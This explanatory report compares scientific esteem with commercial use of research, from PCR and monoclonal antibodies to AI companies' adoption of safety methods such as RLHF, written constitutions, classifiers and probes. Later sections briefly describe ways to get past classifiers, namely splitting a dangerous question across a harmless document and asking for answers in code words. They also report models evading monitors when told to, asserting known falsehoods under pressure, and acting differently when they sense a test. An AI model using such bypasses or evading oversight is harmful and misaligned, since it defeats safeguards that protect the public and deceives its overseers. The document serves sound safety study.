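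Scientists and inventors both recognised the importance of Köhler and Milstein's paper on producing monoclonal antibodies. By 2013 it had about 11,000 scientific citations, and 1,749 US patents referred to it, the fifth-highest number among the papers studied in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*. Köhler and Milstein shared a Nobel Prize in 1984. But nobody patented the technique. The Medical Research Council had alerted the government body that handled such patents, but that body didn't file in time and later wrote that it could see no immediate practical use for the technique.

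Other organisations made the money from monoclonal antibodies. American regulators approved the first monoclonal antibody drug in 1986, to treat the rejection of transplanted kidneys. Humira, an antibody developed with later techniques to treat arthritis and other immune diseases, had sales of about $21 billion in 2022. Its owner, AbbVie, used more than 100 patents to keep rival versions out of the United States until 2023. The patents were very valuable, but many covered matters like dosing and manufacturing, and few biologists would call them important science.

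The *polymerase chain reaction*, or PCR, a method of copying DNA, brought both esteem and profit. Kary Mullis thought of it in 1983 while working at Cetus, a biotechnology firm in California. Heat separates the two strands of a DNA molecule, short pieces of DNA mark the section to copy, and an enzyme builds a new partner for each strand. Each round can double the number of copies, so 30 rounds can turn one molecule into about a billion (2³⁰).

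Cetus filed for a patent in March 1985, and *Science* published the first paper to use the method that December. The firm received its main patents in 1987 and sold the rights to the drug company Roche for $300 million in 1991. Mullis won a Nobel Prize in 1993, although *Nature* and *Science* had both rejected his own paper on the method.

The chemical company DuPont challenged Cetus's PCR patents in court, arguing that academic researchers had already described the idea in the early 1970s. A jury sided with Cetus in 1991. If it had sided with DuPont, PCR would have been just as useful and famous, but Cetus would have had far less to sell.

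PCR also had an unusual market because many of its first customers were scientists. The people who cited the method were often the people who bought the machines and enzymes. The buyers of a drug are patients, hospitals and insurers, who don't care how many papers cite the research behind it. Citations may therefore predict profit better for research tools than for medicines. Researchers could test this by comparing patents on research tools with patents on drugs in the existing data.

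## Can a paper's commercial potential be predicted apart from its scientific impact?

References to papers in patents show which papers firms used, but they appear years after the paper and can't reveal promising research that firms overlooked. Masclans and colleagues tried to use only a paper's abstract to estimate its *commercial potential*, the chance that a firm will expect to gain from building on it. They scored scientific potential separately, and the two scores had a correlation of just 0.22 across 5.2 million papers, so the two can be separated to some extent. But the commercial score predicts references in patents, and its link to revenue is less certain.

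### How the models learn

Masclans and colleagues counted a paper as commercially useful if at least one patent cited it and the owner later paid to renew that patent. About 5% of the papers in their data met this test. They used SciBERT, a language model trained on 1.14 million scientific papers, to turn each paper's abstract into a list of numbers representing its content. They then trained a neural network to predict from those numbers whether a renewed patent would cite the paper.

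They trained 21 models, one for each year from 2000 to 2020, so that no model could learn from patents that came after the papers it scored. They trained the 2020 model on papers published between 2006 and 2015, and on patents and renewals up to 2019. They left out later papers because the first renewal comes about four years after a patent is granted, so those papers would all have looked like failures.

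Each model learned from 10,000 papers that a renewed patent had cited and 10,000 that no renewed patent had cited. This even split makes the rare successes easier to learn from, but the resulting score is not a literal probability. The average score in the main test was 0.49, while renewed patents cited only 7% of the papers.

The usual accuracy measure for such models is the *AUROC*. It is the chance that, given one paper that a renewed patent cited and one that none did, the model scores the first higher. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The models averaged 0.82 on papers held back from training, but only 0.73 in computing, perhaps because software firms patent less of what they invent.

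Masclans and colleagues used the same method to predict scientific potential, measured by whether a paper would receive more than 16 citations from other papers, the median in their sample. These models averaged only 0.71. Topic may explain the difference, since papers in some subjects, such as astronomy, rarely lead to patents, but every subject has some highly cited papers.

SciBERT's training data included papers published up to about 2018, so the model might have picked up hints about which discoveries later succeeded. If that had inflated the results, accuracy should have dropped for later papers, but it hardly changed, going from 0.820 to 0.816.

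### Do firms use the papers with high scores?

The main test covered 5.2 million papers from 126 American research universities, published between 2000 and 2020.

| Commercial potential | Share cited by a renewed patent |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.72% |
| Second quarter | 3.50% |
| Third quarter | 9.84% |
| Highest quarter | 15.56% |

The highest quarter contains just over half of all papers cited by renewed patents. But 84% of the papers in that quarter were not cited by a renewed patent, partly because some were too recent for a patent citing them to have come up for renewal.

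Much of the gap between the quarters probably comes from topic. In biology, words like "antiviral" and "metastatic" are unusually common in high-scoring abstracts, while "nest" and "forests" are unusually common in low-scoring ones. People could guess without a neural network that firms patent more antiviral research than research on nests or forests.

Masclans and colleagues compared papers from the same field, year and university, and adjusted for the authors' and journals' track records. A paper with commercial potential one standard deviation above the average had a 12.1% chance of being cited by a renewed patent, compared with 7.4% for an average paper. The difference is large even after these adjustments, but the fields are so broad that a biology paper on antivirals could be compared with one on nests.

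Based on the coefficients from the same analysis, a paper one standard deviation higher in scientific potential was about 0.9 percentage points more likely to appear in a renewed patent, with commercial potential held constant. This small positive link, like the positive correlation between the two scores, counts against the idea that scientists and firms want opposite things.

The scores are too imprecise to show how closely scientific and commercial potential are related. In a smaller set of 96,564 papers from one university, the scientific score had a correlation of only 0.06 with the citations papers actually received, about the same as the commercial score did. Skewed citation counts and differences in the papers' ages lower both correlations. But for the same papers, actual citations from other papers and from patents had a correlation of 0.34, so they were more closely related than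 the two scores were. One possible reason is that a paper's fame after publication attracts both scientists and firms, and that fame can't be predicted from its abstract.

### What happened to one university's inventions?

References in patents are an indirect sign of what firms want, so Masclans and colleagues also used the confidential records of a major university's technology transfer office. Researchers report possible inventions to this office, which decides whether to pay to patent and market them. Firms then decide whether to sign an agreement or buy a licence.

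The records didn't show which papers described which inventions, so Masclans and colleagues matched them by author, date and title similarity. This linked 13,445 papers to 2,728 inventions. The table shows how much the chance of each outcome rises when a paper scores one standard deviation higher. The figures for scientific potential are calculated from the study's coefficients.

| Outcome for an invention linked to the paper | Commercial potential, percentage points | Scientific potential, percentage points |
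|---|---|---|
| Researchers report it to the university | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| The university invests in it | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| The university files for a patent | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| A firm signs an agreement | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| A firm buys a licence | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| It earns revenue | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The rise of 0.7 percentage points in the chance of revenue is small in absolute terms, but few papers lead to any revenue, so it is a 41% increase over the usual rate. Masclans and colleagues conclude that scientific potential was related only to revenue and not to the other outcomes, although their estimates for agreements and licences are borderline.

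Most of the papers had no reported invention, so these results largely reflect whether researchers reported one at all. They reported an invention for 25% of papers in the top quarter by commercial potential and 5% of those in the bottom quarter.

Scientific potential mattered more once researchers had reported an invention. An invention whose papers had commercial potential one standard deviation above average had a 54% chance of receiving investment, compared with 50% for an average one. The same increase in scientific potential was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points. Higher scores on both measures were also associated with the decision to patent. The office may have favoured admired science because it makes a better investment, or simply because it is impressive.

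Later results were too inconclusive to separate these explanations. Among 1,305 inventions the university had invested in, neither score clearly predicted licences, start-ups or revenue. Masclans and colleagues suggest that the office's decisions had already captured most of the information in the commercial score. Collider bias could also hide a link, since an invention with a low score probably needed some other strength to win investment. Either way, the records don't show that the score can improve on the judgment of experts who have already examined an invention.

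Share prices also provide some evidence. In a sample of about 300,000 patents owned by listed companies, Masclans and colleagues gave each patent the commercial score of its highest-scoring paper. Moving from the lowest possible score to the highest was associated with about 35% higher patent value, as measured by share prices. But they compared patents within the same technology class and year, not within the same firm, so part of the difference may come from which firms own the patents.

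### Reputation as a search shortcut

Firms can't read millions of papers, so they may look first at researchers whose work has proved useful before. Masclans and colleagues tested this by comparing papers with similar commercial potential from more and less prominent sources. They measured a researcher's prominence with a commercial version of the *h-index*, which is 10 if patents have cited ten of the researcher's papers at least ten times each. They classed the top 20% as prominent.

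Among papers in the top quarter by commercial potential, renewed patents cited 17.19% of those by prominent researchers and 10.14% of those by others. The shares were similar for papers in journals with strong and weak records in patents, at 16.29% and 9.35% respectively. Papers from prominent universities also had an advantage, but it disappeared after accounting for the researchers' prominence.

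This kind of prominence differs from scientific esteem. A researcher's h-index based on paper citations made almost no difference to whether renewed patents cited their commercially promising papers. A journal's scientific standing was slightly negatively associated with such citations. By the study's coefficients, among journals with similar patent records, a paper with a commercial score of 0.85 was about 3 percentage points less likely to be cited by a renewed patent if its journal had high scientific impact.

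A shortcut like this can make reputation predict use even when reputation is unrelated to usefulness. Suppose 1,000 papers are equally promising, and 200 of them are by well-known researchers. A firm has time to read 250, so it reads those 200 and 50 of the other 800, and finds a use for one in ten of those it reads. It therefore uses 20 of the 200 papers by well-known researchers (10%) and five of the other 800 (0.6%). Anyone who looked only at the patents would conclude that the well-known researchers did far more useful work.

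But the gap doesn't prove that firms are neglecting good research. Prominent researchers may do better work in ways that an abstract doesn't show, or have closer ties to industry. Some also cite their own papers in their patents. The races to solve protein structures provide stronger evidence that reputation matters, because rival teams had made the same discovery, but that evidence covers attention from scientists rather than firms.

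Masclans and colleagues also report that researchers without prominence wrote 64% of the high-potential papers that no renewed patent cited. Most researchers count as non-prominent by definition, so we can't tell much about lost opportunity from this figure without knowing what share of all high-potential papers they wrote.

Scientific esteem seems to have more influence at the university, where inventions by researchers with a higher ordinary h-index were more likely to receive investment and patents. The university's patents may in turn attract firms. 55% more firms cited a high-potential paper in their patents when the university had patented the related invention, although the university may simply have chosen the best inventions to patent.

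### What the score misses

The commercial score is based on whether a renewed patent cites a paper, not on profit. It also has a short horizon. When a renewed patent cited a paper, the first such citation came after an average of 3.5 years. The 2020 model counted a 2012 paper as a success only if a patent citing it had been renewed by 2019, which meant the patent had to be granted by about 2015. The model would have learned to treat a discovery as a failure if firms took 15 years to use it.

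A deeper problem is that the models learn from what firms have done. If firms overlooked a kind of research because they didn't know about it, similar papers will get low scores. If firms start choosing research by its score, their choices will become training data for later models, and this could reinforce the same habits.

Anyone can now look up scores on a public website, Scientifiq.ai. In *Can AI Predict the Commercial Value of the Next Scientific Breakthrough?*, the Fuqua School of Business recommends the tool to companies, universities and government funders, and suggests that it could draw attention to valuable work at less prominent institutions. That is plausible because the models don't see authors' names, but it will work only for research that resembles what firms have already used.

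Researchers might also write abstracts to get higher scores. Masclans and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite 50,000 abstracts to sound more commercial without changing the science. The average score didn't change significantly, but the rewritten abstracts were less likely to score very high or very low. Adding commercial language therefore doesn't seem to raise scores, though wording does affect them. The test didn't cover researchers choosing different topics to raise their scores.

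### Newer measures and uses

McCarthy, Amarasiri and Gong (2026), in *Translation Readiness Index*, trained a model to recognise papers that describe the same invention as a patent. They compared these papers with others from the same journals, years and subfields where possible, which makes it harder for the model to rely on topic. The model's AUROC was 0.774. Words such as "design", "prototype" and "novel" were more common in the papers linked to patents, while words such as "investigated" and "revealed" were more common in the others.

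McCarthy and colleagues also benchmarked their index against the commercial score from Masclans and colleagues. For 694 papers from the University of Western Australia, the average commercial score rose from below 0.50 to above 0.70 as the index increased. This is only modest support for either measure, because both are trained on abstracts and patents and could make the same mistakes. McCarthy and colleagues warn that their index can undervalue research applied through medical guidelines, public policy or open-source software, and they advise against using it alone to decide funding.

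In *SciImpact*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how well language models predict different kinds of success. The models read two abstracts and had to pick the one that had done better. The best model for these three tasks was right 83.7% of the time for scientific awards, 69.9% for paper citations and 64.0% for references in patents, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The patent result is much lower than the 0.82 that Masclans and colleagues report, but the task was harder. At least five patents had cited each paper in a pair, and the model had to pick the paper with at least twice as many patent citations as the other. An abstract may therefore be more useful for predicting whether patents will cite a paper than for predicting which of two patent-cited papers will be cited more.

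Zhu and colleagues also found that models trained on all seven kinds of success in their data were more accurate than models trained on one kind at a time. This suggests that different kinds of success have something in common, although the combined models also had more data to learn from.

A later version of Yue's (2023) *I, Google*, as described by Masclans and colleagues, used their two scores to study how corporate involvement changes AI research. It found that corporate support raised the commercial potential of AI projects and lowered their scientific potential. This is closer to the conflict that Gittelman and Kogut proposed than any result in the university data. But both scores are predictions from abstracts, and the commercial models are less accurate in computing than in most other fields. Companies could be steering researchers towards useful but less admired work, or only towards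 topics that usually appear in patents.

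## How could one test whether AI companies use their admired safety papers?

Researchers could see from patents which papers biotechnology firms built on, but AI safety methods leave no such public record. If a company finds a better way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, it can simply start using the method, and outsiders learn of the change only if the company tells them.

We want to detect *deployed safety practices*, meaning the training methods, tests, filters, monitors and release rules that a company applies to models in use. Much of the public evidence comes from *system cards*, the documents that AI companies publish with new models to report their tests and safeguards.

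### Where does the comparison with biotechnology hold?

Like the 116 biotechnology firms, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) employ scientists who publish, and they choose which research to build into products. Other researchers choose which safety papers to cite, while employees with deadlines and budgets choose which methods to apply to the next model. These two groups could easily prefer different work, although some people probably belong to both, like the bridging scientists in biotechnology.

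Companies can also use research from elsewhere, so testing whether a company uses its own admired papers is different from testing whether it uses admired papers in general. Gittelman and Kogut's main test differed from Poege and colleagues' in a similar way.

The comparison is much weaker on disclosure, because no examiner checks system cards for missing references. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, refers to the company's obligations under a Californian law and the EU's AI Act. Some disclosure is therefore required, but these rules cover risks and safeguards, not which paper a safeguard came from. A company might leave out a method to keep it from rivals, or name a famous paper because it makes the model sound safer.

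It is easier to measure how admired a paper is than whether companies use it, but citation records for AI companies are patchy because the companies publish much of their research on their own websites. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no papers by Anthropic in OpenAlex, a large open database of research, and had to collect them from the company's site. Their data also seem to omit the citations of one of the field's best-known papers, in which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions by rewarding the kinds of answers people preferred. That paper had about 13,000 citations, which would have added almost three quarters to the total of 17,709 recorded for all of OpenAI's papers.

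Conference awards and acceptance at selective venues are other ways to identify admired papers. A committee usually makes these decisions soon after a paper is written, often before anyone knows whether a company will use it. But most papers win no award, and posts on company websites aren't eligible for one.

Another problem is that AI companies can adopt a method much faster than patents cite biomedical papers. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced tests based on GPT-Red, an automated agent that invents attacks on other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company then scaled up the approach to train its next model.

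When a company uses a method this quickly, that use may make the paper famous. Researchers probably cite the human-feedback paper partly because OpenAI's products made the method well known, so its 13,000 citations don't show that esteem led to use. A fair test would count only the citations a paper received before a company first used it. The three-year window that Poege and colleagues used for papers would often be too long.

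Safety practices also have no equivalent of a patent's private value. A practice can be profitable without making a model safer. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, which customers will like whether or not it prevents any harm. Other practices can lose money even if they make a model safer. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers have it use tools, such as a web browser, which it says takes significant computing power. Anthropic set the filters on Fable 5.1 cautiously enough that they block some legitimate requests.

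Accepting costs like these is a little like paying to renew a patent. It suggests that the company thinks the practice is worth having, but its reason could be safety, the law or its reputation.

### Four grades of evidence for use

People can mean very different things when they say that a company "uses" a safety paper. We can separate four grades of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

- *Named*: the company cites the paper, or uses the paper's name for the method, in a document about one of its models.
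- *Tried*: the company reports running the method on a production model, meaning one it offers to customers, even if only as an experiment.
- *Applied*: the company uses the method in training, testing or serving its models.
- *Effective*: there is good evidence that the method reduced harm.

A company can apply a method without naming the paper it came from, so meeting a higher grade doesn't always mean meeting the lower ones. A citation alone is weak evidence, because companies cite papers for all the reasons academics do. A trial is better evidence of interest, but the company may have dropped the method afterward.

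Evidence that a company applies a method also needs care, because a filter changes what users receive, while a test changes nothing unless the company acts on the result. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and reported finding that it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false when it judged them to be fairly harmless.

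To show that a method works, a company would need to change that method and nothing else. This is fairly easy for a filter or monitor, which engineers can switch off during a test. To test a training method, they would have to train a second model, which is expensive at the size of the best models. They could use smaller models instead, but the result might not hold for larger ones.

Anthropic gives its model written safety instructions before each conversation on its chat service, claude.ai. This is one of the simplest safety practices, and a company could easily think of it without a famous paper. It is also supported by one of the clearer comparisons. Anthropic reports that the instructions improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations.

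Even a clean comparison can mislead if models behave differently when they notice a test. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2 with *interpretability* tools, which help researchers read a model's internal states. According to the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of the test transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models behave better when they think someone is testing them, good test scores will overstate how much a safety method helps in ordinary use.

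### What can counts of publications show?

Counting papers is much easier than finding out who uses them. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted the technical safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic. It found fewer than 100 papers, and none on *AI control*, the study of how to prevent an AI system from causing damage even if it tries to. Its search relied on keywords in titles and on the companies' websites, so it missed much of Google DeepMind's interpretability research.

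Two years later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a section on AI control that covered monitoring and prevention. The number of papers companies publish on a topic can therefore be a poor guide to what a company will soon do about it.

In a larger count, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five companies and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify the 1,178 papers about safety and reliability. They divided each paper and its citations among its authors' institutions, so that a company would not get full credit for a paper with many outside authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half the credit.

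Across the generative AI papers, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22. For safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. These companies write much of the most admired safety research, so it's reasonable to ask what they do with it.

Strauss and colleagues also found that company research had shifted towards topics that come before a model's release, mainly testing and *alignment*, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Companies studied bias less than before. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They searched for these papers by keyword in titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some.

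Strauss and colleagues worry that researchers are losing touch with how people use AI, and their figures suggest that the public knows too little about that use. But alignment research can still count as used when a company applies it before release, because training at that stage affects everything the model does afterwards.

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their data, and they conclude that such safeguards are almost unresearched, even though companies use them widely. More likely, companies do the research but don't publish it as papers. For instance, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch. It must have studied the filters to know that, but Strauss and colleagues didn't count research reported in system cards.

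A newer count has similar problems. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all published by the end of 2025. A language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share fell at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI, although the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

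Readers pointed out that the count had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share. Companies rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models, so the total research output used to calculate each share is unreliable too.

Suppose a company publishes 20 safety posts every year, while its other posts increase from 10 to 60. Safety's share of its posts falls from 67% to 25%, even though it publishes as much safety research as before. Finke acknowledges that the measure has a doubtful connection to what we want to know, and suggests weighting papers by the effort behind them. That would improve the estimate of how much safety research companies do, but it wouldn't show whether they use it.

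### Which published methods appear in system cards?

We can also start from what companies report about their models and trace it back to the research. The table shows nine published methods that appear in the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describe models released since then.

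| Published method | Company | Reported use | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model against attacks by GPT-Red | OpenAI | Training and testing | Named, applied |
| Instruction hierarchy (a developer's instructions outrank a user's) | OpenAI | Testing | Named, applied |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | OpenAI | Monitoring models in use | Applied |
| Learning from human preferences | Anthropic | Training | Applied |
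| Training a model to follow a written constitution | Anthropic | Training | Applied |
| MASK (does a model lie under pressure?) | Anthropic | Testing | Named, applied |
| Bias Benchmark for Question Answering | Anthropic | Testing | Named, applied |
| SHADE-Arena (can a model do a harmful task unnoticed?) | Anthropic | Testing | Named, applied |
| Reading a model's internal states | Anthropic | Testing | Applied |

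Google has no rows because headings in its report, such as "Inference-time Safeguards and Interventions," describe kinds of safeguards rather than published methods.

Some matches between methods and papers are uncertain. Anthropic says crowd workers help improve its models by choosing between answers. Ouyang and colleagues used this kind of data, but companies can train models on such choices in several ways. Anthropic also published a method in 2022 for making a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. It now trains Claude to follow a much longer constitution. This training could involve the 2022 method, a descendant of it or something quite different.

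Five of the nine methods appear in the table only as tests. Some of these came from outside the companies, including the bias benchmark, created by researchers at New York University, and MASK, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. A company's own papers therefore account for only part of the research it uses.

There is no clear evidence that any of the nine is effective, though GPT-Red comes closest. In OpenAI's tests of *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18.

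But the automated attacks in this test came from GPT-Red itself, and Astra differed from earlier models in many other ways, including its pre-training data. In separate tests on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra also did better against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. This makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. None of these tests measured how much harm the training prevented among real users.

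The evidence on monitoring is more mixed. OpenAI monitors Astra's work inside the company, including its written reasoning, and alerts people who can stop it. The company uses a similar system for customers. But when researchers told Astra to evade the monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI clearly uses the method, but we don't know how well it would work against a model that was trying to hide something.

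The table doesn't show whether admired papers are more likely to be used, because it includes a method only if a company uses it. The human-feedback paper has about 13,000 citations, while the work on GPT-Red is too recent to have many, yet companies apply both methods. Even a complete set of citation counts wouldn't help much unless we also included the papers that companies ignored.

The table also leaves out practices that didn't come from safety papers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists *sandboxing* (isolating a model from other systems) alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Sandboxing was a standard security measure long before anyone applied it to language models.

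### What would a better test look like?

A better test would start with papers instead of system cards. Researchers could take every safety paper that the main companies published over a few years, including those that hardly anyone cited. The 383 company papers that Strauss and colleagues found would be a good starting point. At least two people who don't know how often each paper was cited would then search system cards and other company documents and grade the evidence that a company used the paper.

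Researchers would also need to compare papers on the same topic from the same year, because interpretability papers might be more popular with academics than papers on filters but harder to use in a product.

A sample of a few dozen papers would be too small. Suppose there are 200 papers, and companies apply 20 of the 50 most cited (40%) and 30 of the other 150 (20%). The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

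√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 150) ≈ 0.077,

or about 7.7 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35 points, which is imprecise but at least excludes zero. With only 40 papers and the same percentages, the range would be from −14 to 54 points.

Studying more papers wouldn't solve the problem of selective disclosure. Suppose companies use 20 of 100 famous papers and 20 of 100 obscure ones, so fame makes no difference. If they publicly mention 15 of the famous papers they use but only five of the obscure ones, they will seem three times as likely to use famous papers. Secrecy could also make famous papers seem less used than they are, if companies hide the methods they most admire.

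The best test would be to ask the people who build the models. Economists have surveyed inventors about their patents, and researchers could similarly give a company's engineers a list of famous and obscure papers and ask which ones had changed how they train, test or monitor a model. Engineers might remember the famous papers more easily, so independent reviewers should check a sample of the answers against the company's internal records. Companies might agree to this if the researchers published only totals and kept each company's methods confidential.

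## Which published safety methods have AI companies put into use?

The histories of individual methods are the best evidence of how AI companies use safety research until the companies open their internal records. We can trace five methods from a paper to a product: training on human preferences, training on written principles, filters for dangerous requests, probes that read a model's internal activity, and watermarks for text. Companies have only partly adopted a sixth, the safety case.

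These histories are all of successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies use safety papers. A company that used five of the 10 papers it published could have success stories that look just like those of a company that used five of 500. But the histories do show how a method gets into a product, and whether other scientists admired it first.

### Training on human preferences

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by rewarding it for doing well. It needs a reward that a computer can calculate, such as the score in a video game, and nobody can write a formula for a graceful backflip or a helpful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the computer learn the reward from people's choices instead:

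1. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices.
3. The system practises against the reward model's scores, which produces new clips to compare.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of such methods, adds that the clips last one or two seconds. To save effort, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most.

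The reward model gives each clip a score, then converts the scores into a predicted choice. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, gives the formula:

probability that a person prefers clip A = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. If the person chooses B, training raises B's score relative to A's. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and they could teach it a complex new behaviour with about an hour of their time.

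The 2017 experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI later applied the idea to language models and had people compare written answers instead of video clips. It also added a step before the comparisons, in which the model learned to imitate answers people had written.

In January 2022, after a trial of more than a year, OpenAI made models trained this way the default for customers who build on its technology. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues followed in March, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out in November.

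The method made the product much better for customers. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. The safety gains were smaller. The new models produced somewhat less toxic text but were no less biased. Training on people's choices can also teach a model to tell people what they want to hear.

### Training on written principles

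Having paid workers compare answers is slow, and some of the answers are unpleasant to read. A method that Anthropic published in December 2022 gives much of this work to the model. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it, and Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model chooses which of two answers follows a principle better, and these choices replace human judgments of harmfulness when Anthropic trains the reward model. The method builds directly on learning from human preferences.

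Anthropic released its first Claude models in March 2023 and published their list of principles that May. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), the company later found that Claude struggled to apply the list to new situations. It published a replacement in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a move from a simple list to teaching Claude how to think as well as what to do.

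The new constitution is also far longer, at over 35,000 *tokens* (the words and parts of words that a language model processes). In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) notes that this is more than ten times the length of the standing instructions Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic was using the document before publishing it. In late 2025, Richard Weiss persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was part of the model's training. Without Weiss's discovery, outsiders might have assumed the practice began in January. The dates in any history like this one are therefore the latest possible dates of first use.

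Anthropic's current training probably descends from the 2022 method, though it is harder to say how much of that method survives. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create artificial training examples and to rank Claude's responses. Ranking answers by written principles was a central part of the 2022 method.

The principles have changed more. Most are now explanations instead of rules, although a few absolute bans remain, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

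We don't know how much safer the constitution makes Claude, since measuring that would take a second model trained without it.

### Filters for dangerous requests

A trained model will usually refuse to help with a chemical weapon, but determined users can often find a jailbreak. Companies therefore add *classifiers*, separate models that block conversations that look dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, introduced Anthropic's version. A language model uses a written list of permitted and forbidden content to generate many example conversations. These examples are used to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model writes them.

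Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,000 real conversations from claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months after the paper.

A year after the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two ways around these defences. An attacker could scatter pieces of a dangerous question through a long, harmless document, then ask the model to put them together. The attacker could also ask for an answer in riddles or code words, which seem harmless when a classifier checks the answer without the question.

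Such tricks also make the model less capable. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. This loss of capability provides some protection, but an attacker might find a trick that weakens the model less.

Cunningham and colleagues' solution was a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computing power to run. To reduce this, they added a check that runs first and needs less computing power. Their final design uses a *linear probe*, which reuses calculations Claude has already done. As a language model processes text, it represents each token with thousands of numbers, called *activations*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score for how dangerous the conversation looks.

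A high score from the probe only sends the conversation to the full classifier, so the probe can flag more conversations than necessary. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, it flagged about 5.5% of conversations. The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Live requests refused |
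|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

There is convincing evidence that the cost fell a lot. If the earlier design still added about 25% to the cost of running a model, the final design would add less than 1%.

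Cunningham and colleagues compare their new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Most of that fall didn't come from the new design, since their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of requests.

Despite the large number of attempts, the evidence on security is also limited, because so few attacks succeeded. If the final design were no more secure than the earlier one, we would expect 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design, and none got detailed answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the main testing programme broke the two-classifier design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

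The December trial was a *shadow deployment*, in which a system scores real conversations without affecting what users see. It gives good evidence about cost and false alarms, but it can't show how attackers would respond once the system started blocking them.

### Probes for cyberattacks

Google DeepMind published its own work on probes in the same month as Anthropic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect people asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Someone looking for a flaw in a program may plan to fix it or exploit it.

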